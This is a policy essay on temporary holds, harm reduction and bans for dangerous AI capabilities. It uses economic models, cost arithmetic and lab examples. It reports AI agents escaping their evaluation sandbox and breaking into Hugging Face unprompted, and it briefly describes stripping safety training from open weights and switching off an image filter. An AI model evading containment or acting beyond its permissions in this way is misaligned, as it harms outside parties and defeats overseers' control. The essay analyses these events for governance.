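# Holding Policies for Dangerous AI Capabilities: Temporary Restriction, Harm Reduction and Prohibition

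## What a holding policy is and what it can hold back

A holding policy is a restriction on a dangerous AI capability that ends, or moves to a new stage, once someone has completed a specified piece of work, such as building a defence, writing a rule or running a test. It may cover a whole model or just one of its capabilities, and either the company that trained the model or a government may impose it. Most of the models concerned are "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

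After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks and notes that new legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold the companies accountable. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each delayed training or releasing a model for safety reasons.

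The term "holding policy" is not standard. Researchers have written about pauses, staged release (giving a model to successively larger groups of users) and restricted or "structured" access, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* speaks of "capability restraint". The companies themselves have settled on "pacing", which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the more anodyne term. The choice of word is a poor guide to the act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected "stopping or pausing" AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and in the same essay announced that his company would put off training its next model. It is more useful to ask five things about any such policy:

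1. What does it hold back? This may be a training run, a finished model, one capability of a model, or the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run).
2. From whom? The answer ranges from everybody, the developer's own staff included, to a few categories of user.
3. What triggers it? Usually a test result, sometimes an incident.
4. What ends it? This is the release condition: a date, a test result or an event.
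5. Who decides that the trigger has occurred, and that the hold may end?

A hold differs from similar policies in having a release condition. A permanent ban has none, and an open-ended moratorium may have a clear trigger and a clear authority behind it but no stated condition for ending it. Ordinary product testing differs from a hold because every product goes through it and it ends on schedule unless testers find a problem. For example, OpenAI requires a safety review before any model moves from research to use by its employees, and another before people outside the company can use it, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These reviews are testing, and a hold begins when reviewers find a problem and block the model until it is fixed.

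### Three borderline cases

A pause with no release condition is not a holding policy under this definition, however short it turns out to be. Real announcements tend to fall between that and a pause with a fully specified condition. In August 2026, OpenAI described two interruptions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The first fully qualifies as a hold. It was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) on models meant for deployment, while engineers hardened the research environment and extended their monitoring. The second delayed the company's largest planned training run until smaller runs had supplied more evidence of alignment, meaning evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend. This also counts as a hold, but a loosely specified one, because OpenAI named the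 kind of evidence and not the amount, so an outsider could not have said when the hold was due to end. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a more tightly specified scheme, in which a developer pauses when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resumes only on reaching set safety thresholds.

A ban "until proven safe" is harder to classify because it has a release condition, and its classification depends on whether anyone could meet that condition. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally rising to a "safety case", the evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. It called this an aspiration and acknowledged that making such cases as rigorous for AI as for those industries would be difficult. A rule that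 allowed training to continue on the documentation developers can now write would be a hold, whereas a rule that demanded aviation-grade proof would work as a prohibition for now, and its supporters would mostly be content with that. Whether such a ban is a hold or a prohibition therefore depends partly on the state of safety research, and can change.

The remaining case is a model that its developer sells only to vetted customers, a restriction that may be permanent or temporary. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access, with the most capable systems open only to vetted organisations under logging and identity checks. This is a standing restriction, which lasts for as long as the system belongs in the top tier. But their scheme also allows a regulator to place a system provisionally one tier higher than its capability warrants,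 until the developer has shown that its safeguards work. The provisional placement is a hold, and only its release condition distinguishes it from the standing restriction, since both can use the same list of approved customers.

### Where a developer or a state can hold

The earliest point for a hold is before pretraining, the long initial stage of training. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that he would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy the company, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A hold at this point is the most complete kind, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. It is also the hardest to tie to evidence, because nobody can test the model, so the trigger has to be a forecast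 or a general wish for more caution. Amodei said that no specific incident lay behind Anthropic's delay. Governments can also act at this stage by controlling the inputs to training. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points to the US export controls of October 2022 on AI chips going to China, and to the identity checks that cloud companies already run on customers who rent computing power.

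A developer can also withhold a finished model from its own staff. This matters because employees use new models for practical work, including work on later models. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for any significantly more capable model, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

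Most people think of a holding policy as applying at public release. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The US government gained a modest role at this stage in 2026, when an executive order told agencies to use classified tests to determine which systems count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such a model could then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) notes that the programme is voluntary. Amodei's proposed legislation would go further and let authorities block a release.

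Developers can also release a model but hold back part of what it can do. They train models to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block forbidden ones. They can also remove material from the training data, as OpenAI did when it filtered violent and sexual images out of the data for DALL-E 2, an image generator. Holds on single capabilities leave most uses unaffected, but they depend on accurate targeting. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell found that DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They call the underlying problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because a restriction may prevent more legitimate use than misuse. They think restricting capabilities is justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and a targeted restriction is available.

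The last point is the publication of weights, which, unlike the others, nobody can undo. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch how people use it, limit the rate of requests, cut off an account, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. Toh and Jain observe that the developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Determined users can also soon remove safeguards inside the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A safety test of the published model is therefore weak evidence about the safety of versions that other people make from it.

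Earlier decisions can be reversed to different degrees. A developer can restart a delayed training run, losing only time. It can withdraw a model from its staff or the public, but a customer keeps any working attack program already obtained, and any successor the model helped to build remains. It can tighten or loosen refusals and classifiers while the model is in service. An unsure developer can withhold the weights now and publish them later, but cannot recall them once published. Theft has the same effect as publication, which is why the company policies surveyed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) pair their limits on deployment with commitments to guard the weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. This is not a case against open weights in general, which allow private use, independent auditing and reproducible research. Toh and Jain themselves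 would keep weights open for less capable systems.

### Misuse and loss of control

Which of these points matters most depends on the danger. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Loss of control is the danger that the model itself acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it, whether or not anyone wants harm.

Keeping a model from the public does a good deal to prevent misuse by outsiders, but it may do very little to prevent loss of control, because a model can cause damage while its developer is still testing it. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes such a case at OpenAI in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, the company's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed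 them to target it. Only a hold on training, testing or internal use, or much stronger containment, could have prevented this. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this risk. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, while a model at the Critical level needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### Fixed-capability targets, frontier targets and thresholds

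In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two cost trends that affect how long any hold can be expected to work. Training the best model in the world costs more each year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, reaching it again costs less each year. A policy with a frontier target covers the most advanced systems at the time, which need enormous computing clusters that a government can find and count. A policy with a fixed-capability target covers a set ability, such as helping a novice to attack the US power grid, and the equipment needed for that ability keeps shrinking. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often be done on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

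Toner uses uranium as a comparison. If the quantity and enrichment needed for a bomb had fallen every year since 1945, inspectors would have begun with a few large plants and ended up having to monitor anyone who owned a sizeable plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI chips face the same problem if they are meant to stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but limiting how many organisations can build the largest clusters is far more realistic. Most misuse requires a fixed level of capability, since a terrorist does not need the best model, only one that is good enough. A hold against misuse therefore works for a limited time, which Toner calls the "adaptation buffer". She expressly leaves loss of control out of her argument.

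A restriction on either kind of target needs a starting point. A capability threshold sets that point at a defined level of dangerous ability. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* lists several near-synonyms, including "red lines", "critical capability levels" and "intolerable risk thresholds". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states the conditional logic most plainly: if a model has capability X, then certain protections must be in place. People can accept this rule without agreeing on when, or whether, X will arrive.

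The difficulty is measuring X. Regulators have often used the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Regulators can apply such a threshold before training starts. It works well when X is the frontier, but when X is a fixed capability it becomes outdated, because better methods let later models reach the same ability with less computation and so stay below the threshold. Direct tests of what a model can do in biology or hacking avoid this problem, but they cost more and can miss uses that the testers did not think of. OpenAI has since suggested a more general measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes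 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Perplexity may track the frontier well enough, but it does not show whether a model has a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into a bank.

### An example: a model that finds and exploits software flaws

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write programs to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI describes the Critical level for cybersecurity in roughly these terms in *Path to Astra*, which announced the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

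The developer wants to hold back the ability to attack programs, but this is hard to separate from the ability to repair them. An engineer fixing a program and a criminal planning to break into it both start by looking for the flaw. The developer could keep the entire model private, which is simple but wasteful, or release it with classifiers that block advanced security work and accept that some honest engineers will find the model useless for their job.

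The hold applies to the public, but it should not apply to everyone, because the people who maintain widely used software need the model to find the software's flaws before attackers do. So the developer vets users and has to guard against attackers who pose as defenders.

A holding policy takes effect when a model reaches a capability threshold or, in practice, when its developer suspects that it has. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on 7 August 2026, when it judged that the model might be at the Critical level, and confirmed on 1 September that it was. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, the model would have spent more than three weeks under weaker safeguards.

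At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The government's role was small. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release.

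The hold also needs a release condition, and there are at least two candidates. The developer could end the hold when its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them, or when the operators of important systems have repaired the flaws that the model can find. OpenAI itself proposes using the "defender's window", its term for the period before offensive abilities of this kind become widely available, to make such repairs. The first condition can be met before the second. OpenAI can test its own classifiers and decide when they are good enough, and its framework, which requires it to "sufficiently minimize" the risks its model poses, seems to permit release on that basis. A hospital with ten-year-old software may not have patched anything by then, and it will still be exposed when somebody else publishes the weights of a comparable model.

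## The case for holding: time for evidence, defences and norms

The argument for a holding policy is mostly about timing. A person can accept that every capability spreads in the end and still care whether a hospital patches its software before or after a model that can break into it becomes widely available. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The capability could do grave harm.
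2. A release is hard to undo, while whoever imposed a hold can lift it.
3. Time brings evidence about the danger, defences against it, or norms for its use.
4. The hold costs less than the harm it averts.

If all four are true of a capability, somebody should hold it back for now. The case for holding ends when any one of them stops being true. The third and fourth are likely to fail first, because people tend to learn less from each extra month of holding than from the one before, while the downsides of each month stay about the same.

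### How grave and how likely the harm is

Drug discovery provides an example of the first premise. Two researchers used a program called MegaSyn, which proposed new molecules and penalised them for toxicity. In 2021 they changed it to reward toxicity instead and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It produced designs for more than 40,000 toxins, including some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX, though someone would still have had to make the chemicals. Anderljung and Hazell, who recount the episode, note that the pair had built MegaSyn from public data and software.

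In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) considered a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The main objection is that such harms are speculative, while the benefits are known. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) pointed to studies in which AI had already raised productivity, especially among less skilled or experienced workers. Nobody knew whether the feared harms would occur, and the most common fears, such as those about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, resembled earlier ones about information technology and the internet.

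But the premise does not need certainty. A one-in-ten chance of a disaster is worth making sacrifices to reduce if the disaster is bad enough, and Gans himself distinguishes catastrophic risk from the more familiar harms that concern him. Since he wrote, agents have attacked a real company that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei concedes that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, so it is good evidence of how agents may behave but much weaker evidence of how much destruction they could cause. On that second point, Amodei's botnet forecast relies on his judgement, which a reader may reasonably discount.

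### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution. They considered a planner deciding whether to develop wild land. Development can't be undone, but a planner who waits can still build later. When the planner expects to learn more about the land's value, waiting is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, because it keeps the choice open. Claude Henry showed in the same year that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Economists now call the extra value of waiting "option value" or "quasi-option value".

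An example with invented numbers shows how this works for an AI capability. Suppose that releasing a model would bring twenty months of benefit before something better replaced it, but has a 30 per cent chance of leading to harm equal to 40 months of benefit. The expected value of releasing it today is 20 − 12 = 8 months of benefit, which seems to favour release.

Now suppose the developer can wait four months, and tests in that time will reveal for certain whether the harm would occur. The developer then releases only in the safe case, which has a probability of 0.7, and collects the remaining 16 units. The expected value is 0.7 × 16 = 11.2. Waiting is therefore better than releasing today, which was itself better than never releasing.

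Option value supports a hold only where the wait produces information that could change the decision and release is at least partly irreversible. If the tests reveal nothing, the developer who waits and then releases anyway gets 16 − 12 = 4, which is worse than the original 8. If the developer could fully undo a release, and the harm would begin only after the fourth month, the best plan would be to release at once, collect 4 units while learning, and withdraw the model if the news was bad. That plan is worth 4 + 11.2 = 15.2.

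Critics can reply that a hold also has irreversible effects. A developer that waits may never recover its lead over competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held its model Mythos back from February to June 2026 and so probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If AI speeds up medicine, some patients who would otherwise have lived will also die during a delay. This argument matters to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

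This objection is right that the months already lost to a hold can't be recovered. But those losses stop growing when the hold ends, whereas an attacker can go on using published weights indefinitely. This is a difference of degree, and it shrinks if the hold outlasts its purpose. That can happen because a restriction can gain defenders, such as approved customers who like having a tool their competitors lack. The second premise is therefore more plausible for a hold with a definite release condition than for one that continues until someone decides to end it.

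### Collingridge's dilemma and learning while waiting

The third premise faces a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can control it fairly easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to know what to control. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended choices that remain easy to correct, so that a mistake does less harm.

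A holding policy is meant to avoid the dilemma by stopping the spread of a technology while people continue to learn about it. This can only work if they can learn about the technology without spreading it. Two economic models reach nearly opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about whether that is possible.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast a society should adopt a new general-purpose technology when it can learn about the risks over time. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity, and some sectors cannot switch back. They give the example of schools,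 which may be unable to remove language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so a planner who starts out cautious becomes more confident. A sector should change over once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

α*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > μλη [ *Q*<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − *g*<sub>O</sub>) − (α − δ)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − *g*<sub>N</sub>) ]

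*Q*<sub>N</sub> and *Q*<sub>O</sub> are the quality of the new and old technologies, *g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>O</sub> are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage δ exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ converts future losses to their present value.

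The sectors with the least potential for damage should therefore switch first and the most dangerous ones last. Adoption should typically start slowly and speed up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. More surprisingly, if potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Its misuse becomes more harmful each year, and a short delay gives up only a small part of its benefit, much of which lies in the future. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

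Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 per cent initial chance of disaster. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Each sector has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

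These decades are not a sound basis for setting the length of a hold. The 20 per cent is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, which was about 10 per cent. The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by waiting in the early years. And the planner controls the whole economy, with no foreign rival that could adopt the technology first. The order of adoption, from least to most dangerous, does carry over to AI policy, as does the warning that rapid progress can be a reason for delay.

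The model also assumes that beliefs about the danger improve over time, whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and builds a two-period model on the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only through use. In that model, wider adoption of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover that it is harmful before they decide what to do in the second.

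Suppose that adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period and, with probability μ, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the planner can reverse adoption, it should go ahead in full whenever

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b* > 0,

where δ is now the weight given to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit of carrying on if no harm has appeared. With a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a weight of 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm was below 33 per cent. A planner who learns by using the technology should adopt at anything up to about 49 per cent, accepting an expected loss at first in order to find out. If adoption is irreversible, the case for caution returns, although Gans finds that even a planner who expects more harm than good may want some limited early use for the sake of what it teaches.

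Neither assumption fits dangerous AI capabilities exactly. Testers can measure in a laboratory whether a model finds flaws in software, and OpenAI classed Astra as Critical before releasing it. The industry also learned from the Hugging Face break-in without a public release, though the break-in harmed an outside company. Tests are much less able to show how criminals would combine a model with their other tools, or how quickly administrators would install the patches it makes possible. A small release to users who report back can supply some of this information. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn about misuse, and they suggest further work on experiments in a few sectors. On present evidence, the third premise supports staged release better than it supports keeping a model entirely private.

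Holding a capability back is meant to allow time for defences, laws and norms as well as evidence. People have to write, test and install defences, and political institutions move slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares these institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

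A slow legislature may waste a short delay as easily as a long one. Gans makes a related point when he recommends pairing any delay with measures to ensure that the necessary learning takes place. The case for delay therefore depends on what people will do with the time, and it is stronger when the developer has named the work, who will do it and what result would count as finishing it.

### What a hold costs

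The fourth premise compares the drawbacks of a hold with the harm it prevents. In the earlier example, a hold was worthwhile because it revealed whether a capability was harmful. A hold can also be worthwhile because it makes the capability less harmful, for instance by giving software companies time to repair their products.

With one month's benefit again as the unit, and the same 30 per cent chance of harm worth 40, the expected harm of releasing now is 0.3 × 40 = 12. A four-month hold forgoes 4 units of benefit. If the work done during those months halves the expected harm, the hold prevents 6 units of harm, for a net gain of 2. It breaks even if the work reduces the expected harm by a third. If the chance of harm were only 10 per cent, the expected harm would be 4, and the hold would break even only if the work removed the danger altogether.

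The same arithmetic shows when to end the hold. A further month is justified only if it reduces expected harm by at least one unit. Suppose that the first two months of patching reduce expected harm from 12 units to 8, and the next two reduce it from 8 to 6. All of the net gain comes from the first two months, because the reduction in the next two only offsets the loss from waiting. A fifth month would probably be a mistake, even though some danger would remain.

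This calculation leaves out a good deal. Some of the omissions favour a shorter hold or none:

- A rival may release a similar model in the second month. The harm then arrives anyway, and the holder has paid for protection that nobody received.
- The prospect of restrictions can discourage people from inventing things in the first place. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.
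- The benefit of a new model may grow from month to month, so that four months cost more than 4.

Other considerations favour holding. Restricted access lets the most useful work continue, so the public loses less than the full benefit of each month. The calculation also treats a 30 per cent chance of losing 40 as no worse than a certain loss of 12. Most people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid the gamble, and it is not clear that months of benefit can measure a harm as large as human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out risk aversion, and they acknowledge that how averse people are to risk can change the answer substantially.

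Who decides on a hold also matters, because the developer loses sales and some of its lead, while most of the harm averted would have fallen on other people. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies that bear only part of the social damage adopt the technology too early, and sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform might profit from an AI system that spreads disinformation, even if the effect on democracy is disastrous. One remedy in the model is a tax equal to the expected damage that a company would otherwise ignore. Another is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors choose freely and bars high-risk ones from using the technology until a set date. This bar is the closest thing in the model to a holding policy, and Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of it always improves on leaving companies to themselves. They do not claim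 that a regulator would find the right version, which requires some knowledge of how much damage each sector could do.

### When a restriction is worth imposing

A hold also gives up fewer benefits if most of the uses it blocks are harmful. Anderljung and Hazell focus on this condition, and their test applies to any restriction on capabilities, temporary or permanent. It begins with what they call the Misuse Chain: somebody acquires the capabilities needed for a harmful act and carries it out, the act causes harm, and society responds. A government can intervene at any of these stages. For AI-written propaganda, it could limit access to the model, slow the spread of the posts, or punish the people responsible.

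They generally prefer the later stages. A court examining a fraud knows what the defendant did with the text, but a developer deciding whether to answer a request usually doesn't know how the answer will be used. This is why societies mostly punish crimes after the event instead of trying to remove everyone's ability to commit them. But they point to exceptions such as chemical and nuclear weapons, where defence is difficult and punishment comes too late. These exceptions are why their test requires grave potential harm and inadequate alternatives, as well as a targeted restriction.

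The Misuse-Use Tradeoff in a particular case depends on two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent divided by the share of that benefit it would remove. Multiplying the two gives the harm averted divided by the benefit lost, so a restriction is worth imposing if the product is greater than one, leaving aside the cost of running it.

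For example, suppose that misuse of a model does half as much harm as legitimate use does good, and that a filter blocks 80 per cent of the misuse and 10 per cent of the legitimate use. The Value Ratio is 0.5 and the Targetedness Ratio is 8. Their product is 4, so the harm the filter prevents is four times the benefit it destroys. Real tools can be much less precise. Anderljung and Hazell mention an early OpenAI detector that correctly flagged 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing, a ratio of about 2.9. A restriction with that accuracy would prevent more harm than the benefit it destroyed only if misuse did more than about a third as much harm as legitimate use did good.

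The test leads to different policies for different dangers. For toxin design, they favour offering the models only through a developer's own service, with a filter on highly toxic compounds and an approval process for scientists working on antidotes. They add that controls on chemical suppliers probably matter more. Fraudulent emails tailored to a particular victim are harder to restrict, because a request for one looks much like a request for a marketing email. The developer may do better to log suspicious requests and help others detect the fraudulent emails.

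Finding software flaws falls between these cases. The harm could be very large, but attackers and defenders make nearly identical requests, so restricting requests by content works poorly, and restricting them by user may work better. The Misuse Chain also suggests when a hold on this capability should end. Part of the case for restricting access is that later defences are inadequate, and this weakens as operators patch their systems. At some point the restriction begins to do more harm than it prevents.

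### Preparing to regulate

Governments, like developers, can preserve options. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock begin with a version of Collingridge's dilemma: a government that acts too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, but one that acts too late may have lost the chance to influence the outcome. They reject leaving the matter to the market, because competition can lead companies to underinvest in safety and the gravest risks fall on other people. They also reject strict precautionary rules, because these offer little guidance about what to regulate and might drive development to more permissive countries.

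They propose instead that a government develop the ability to regulate before deciding how much to regulate. The government would require developers to report information, protect employees who disclose dangers, and share what it learns with allies. It would also write legal definitions that officials can update quickly, build the capacity to test models before deployment, and set voluntary standards for protecting weights from theft. Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and AI companies only a negligible burden. That seems optimistic for one of these measures, mandatory government testing before deployment, which can delay a release and so become a hold itself.

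A reader could accept nearly all of this and still oppose holding back any particular model, but in practice preparation and holding depend on each other. A government without testers cannot tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or whether its developer has met the release condition. Winter and Bullock assume that institutions take a long time to build and that transformative AI could arrive within about ten years. If a dangerous capability appears before the institutions are ready, a government that has only been preparing will have few good choices, and the developer may have to hold the model in the meantime.

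### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei's September essay applies the argument for holding to the frontier as a whole. He wants to slow how fast companies improve their models, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. He says he was convinced by drastically faster progress since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and by the Hugging Face break-in, which had shown how a group of agents could behave. He admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he wrote that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

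Much of his case rests on the third premise. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers spent it on alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he has in mind: more reliable operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, which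 is the study of what happens inside a model.

This is a sensible list, but it does not establish that a year or two would be enough. To show that, Amodei would need some estimate of the present risk and a reason to think that researchers will solve the main problems in alignment in that time. The argument that current models are informative shows only that researchers would learn something, possibly that the problem is harder than they had hoped.

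Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disputes the timetable. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They do not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align an AI system far more capable than people. To some extent the two sides are using different standards. Cutting a risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would be a great improvement, but it would still leave a danger that no aviation regulator would tolerate. Amodei went further in his November essay, however, writing that the right choices could make the risks "very small". A year or two of extra research is much weaker support for that claim.

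A more radical objection is that slowing down does not remove the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. But a slower driver has longer to notice the edge and needs less distance to brake, so the comparison does not settle the question. Häggström and Amodei disagree about whether warning signs will appear early enough for developers to act on them. Amodei thinks the Hugging Face break-in was one such sign. Slowing down is useful if these signs appear, but makes little difference if the first clear sign is the catastrophe itself.

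The available measures may also gain too little time. Lifland's group modelled the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Its median estimates are that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group estimates that Anthropic's own six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. These estimates are very uncertain, but even if they were too low by half, the measures would fall well short of the year that Amodei's argument requires.

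## The case for harm reduction: accept the spread and limit the damage

Harm reduction is the position that policy should accept the spread of a dangerous capability and work to reduce the damage. Its starting point is that if slowing AI development gains only a few months, a government might do better to prepare for the spread than to postpone it. The term comes from drug policy. Writers on AI who hold a similar position mostly use the terms "adaptation" or "resilience", and several of them also support short holds.

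### Origins in drug policy

Harm reduction had forerunners as early as 1926, when Sir Humphrey Rolleston, president of Britain's Royal College of Physicians, proposed treating opium addicts with morphine or heroin. According to *Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic*, Amsterdam opened one of the first needle exchanges in 1984 to control a hepatitis B outbreak, under pressure from a drug users' association called the Junkies' Union. Drucker and Crofts (2017) explain in *Are we anywhere near there yet?* that harm reduction became a movement in the mid to late 1980s mainly because of AIDS. People who injected drugs were infecting one another through shared needles, and a clinic that helped only those willing to give up drugs did nothing to stop the rest from catching the virus and passing it on.

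Researchers at Britain's Addiction Research Unit set out much of the reasoning in *Rethinking drug policies in the context of the acquired immunodeficiency syndrome* (1987). They wrote that prevention is nearly always relative, and that society would have to coexist with drugs and HIV. They expected more from many small gains than from any "master-stroke", and wanted experiments with free needles to continue even if the first results were disappointing.

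A year later, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs told the British government that HIV was a much greater threat than drug misuse. It therefore ranked reducing needle sharing as its first goal, reducing injection next, and abstinence from all drugs last. The government agreed that services should encourage safer drug use, but only "as an intermediate goal" on the way to stopping, according to Hansard (1988). It kept its tough enforcement against suppliers and declined to expand needle exchanges in England until it had more evidence than 15 pilot schemes had provided.

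The evidence on needle exchanges has since been favourable. *A review of the evidence-base for harm reduction approaches to drug use* (Hunt, Ashton and colleagues, 2003) describes an appraisal of 42 studies. Twenty-eight found that the exchanges reduced HIV infection or the behaviour that spreads it, and the other 14 found no effect or a mixture of good and bad effects. Researchers who looked for an increase in drug use did not find one, although drug use varies for so many reasons that a small effect would be hard to detect.

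### How far the comparison with AI holds

The British experience is useful for AI policy because Britain pursued prevention and harm reduction at the same time. Drugs stayed illegal while clinics handed out needles. A government can likewise restrict a model while hospitals prepare for the day when anyone can use a similar one.

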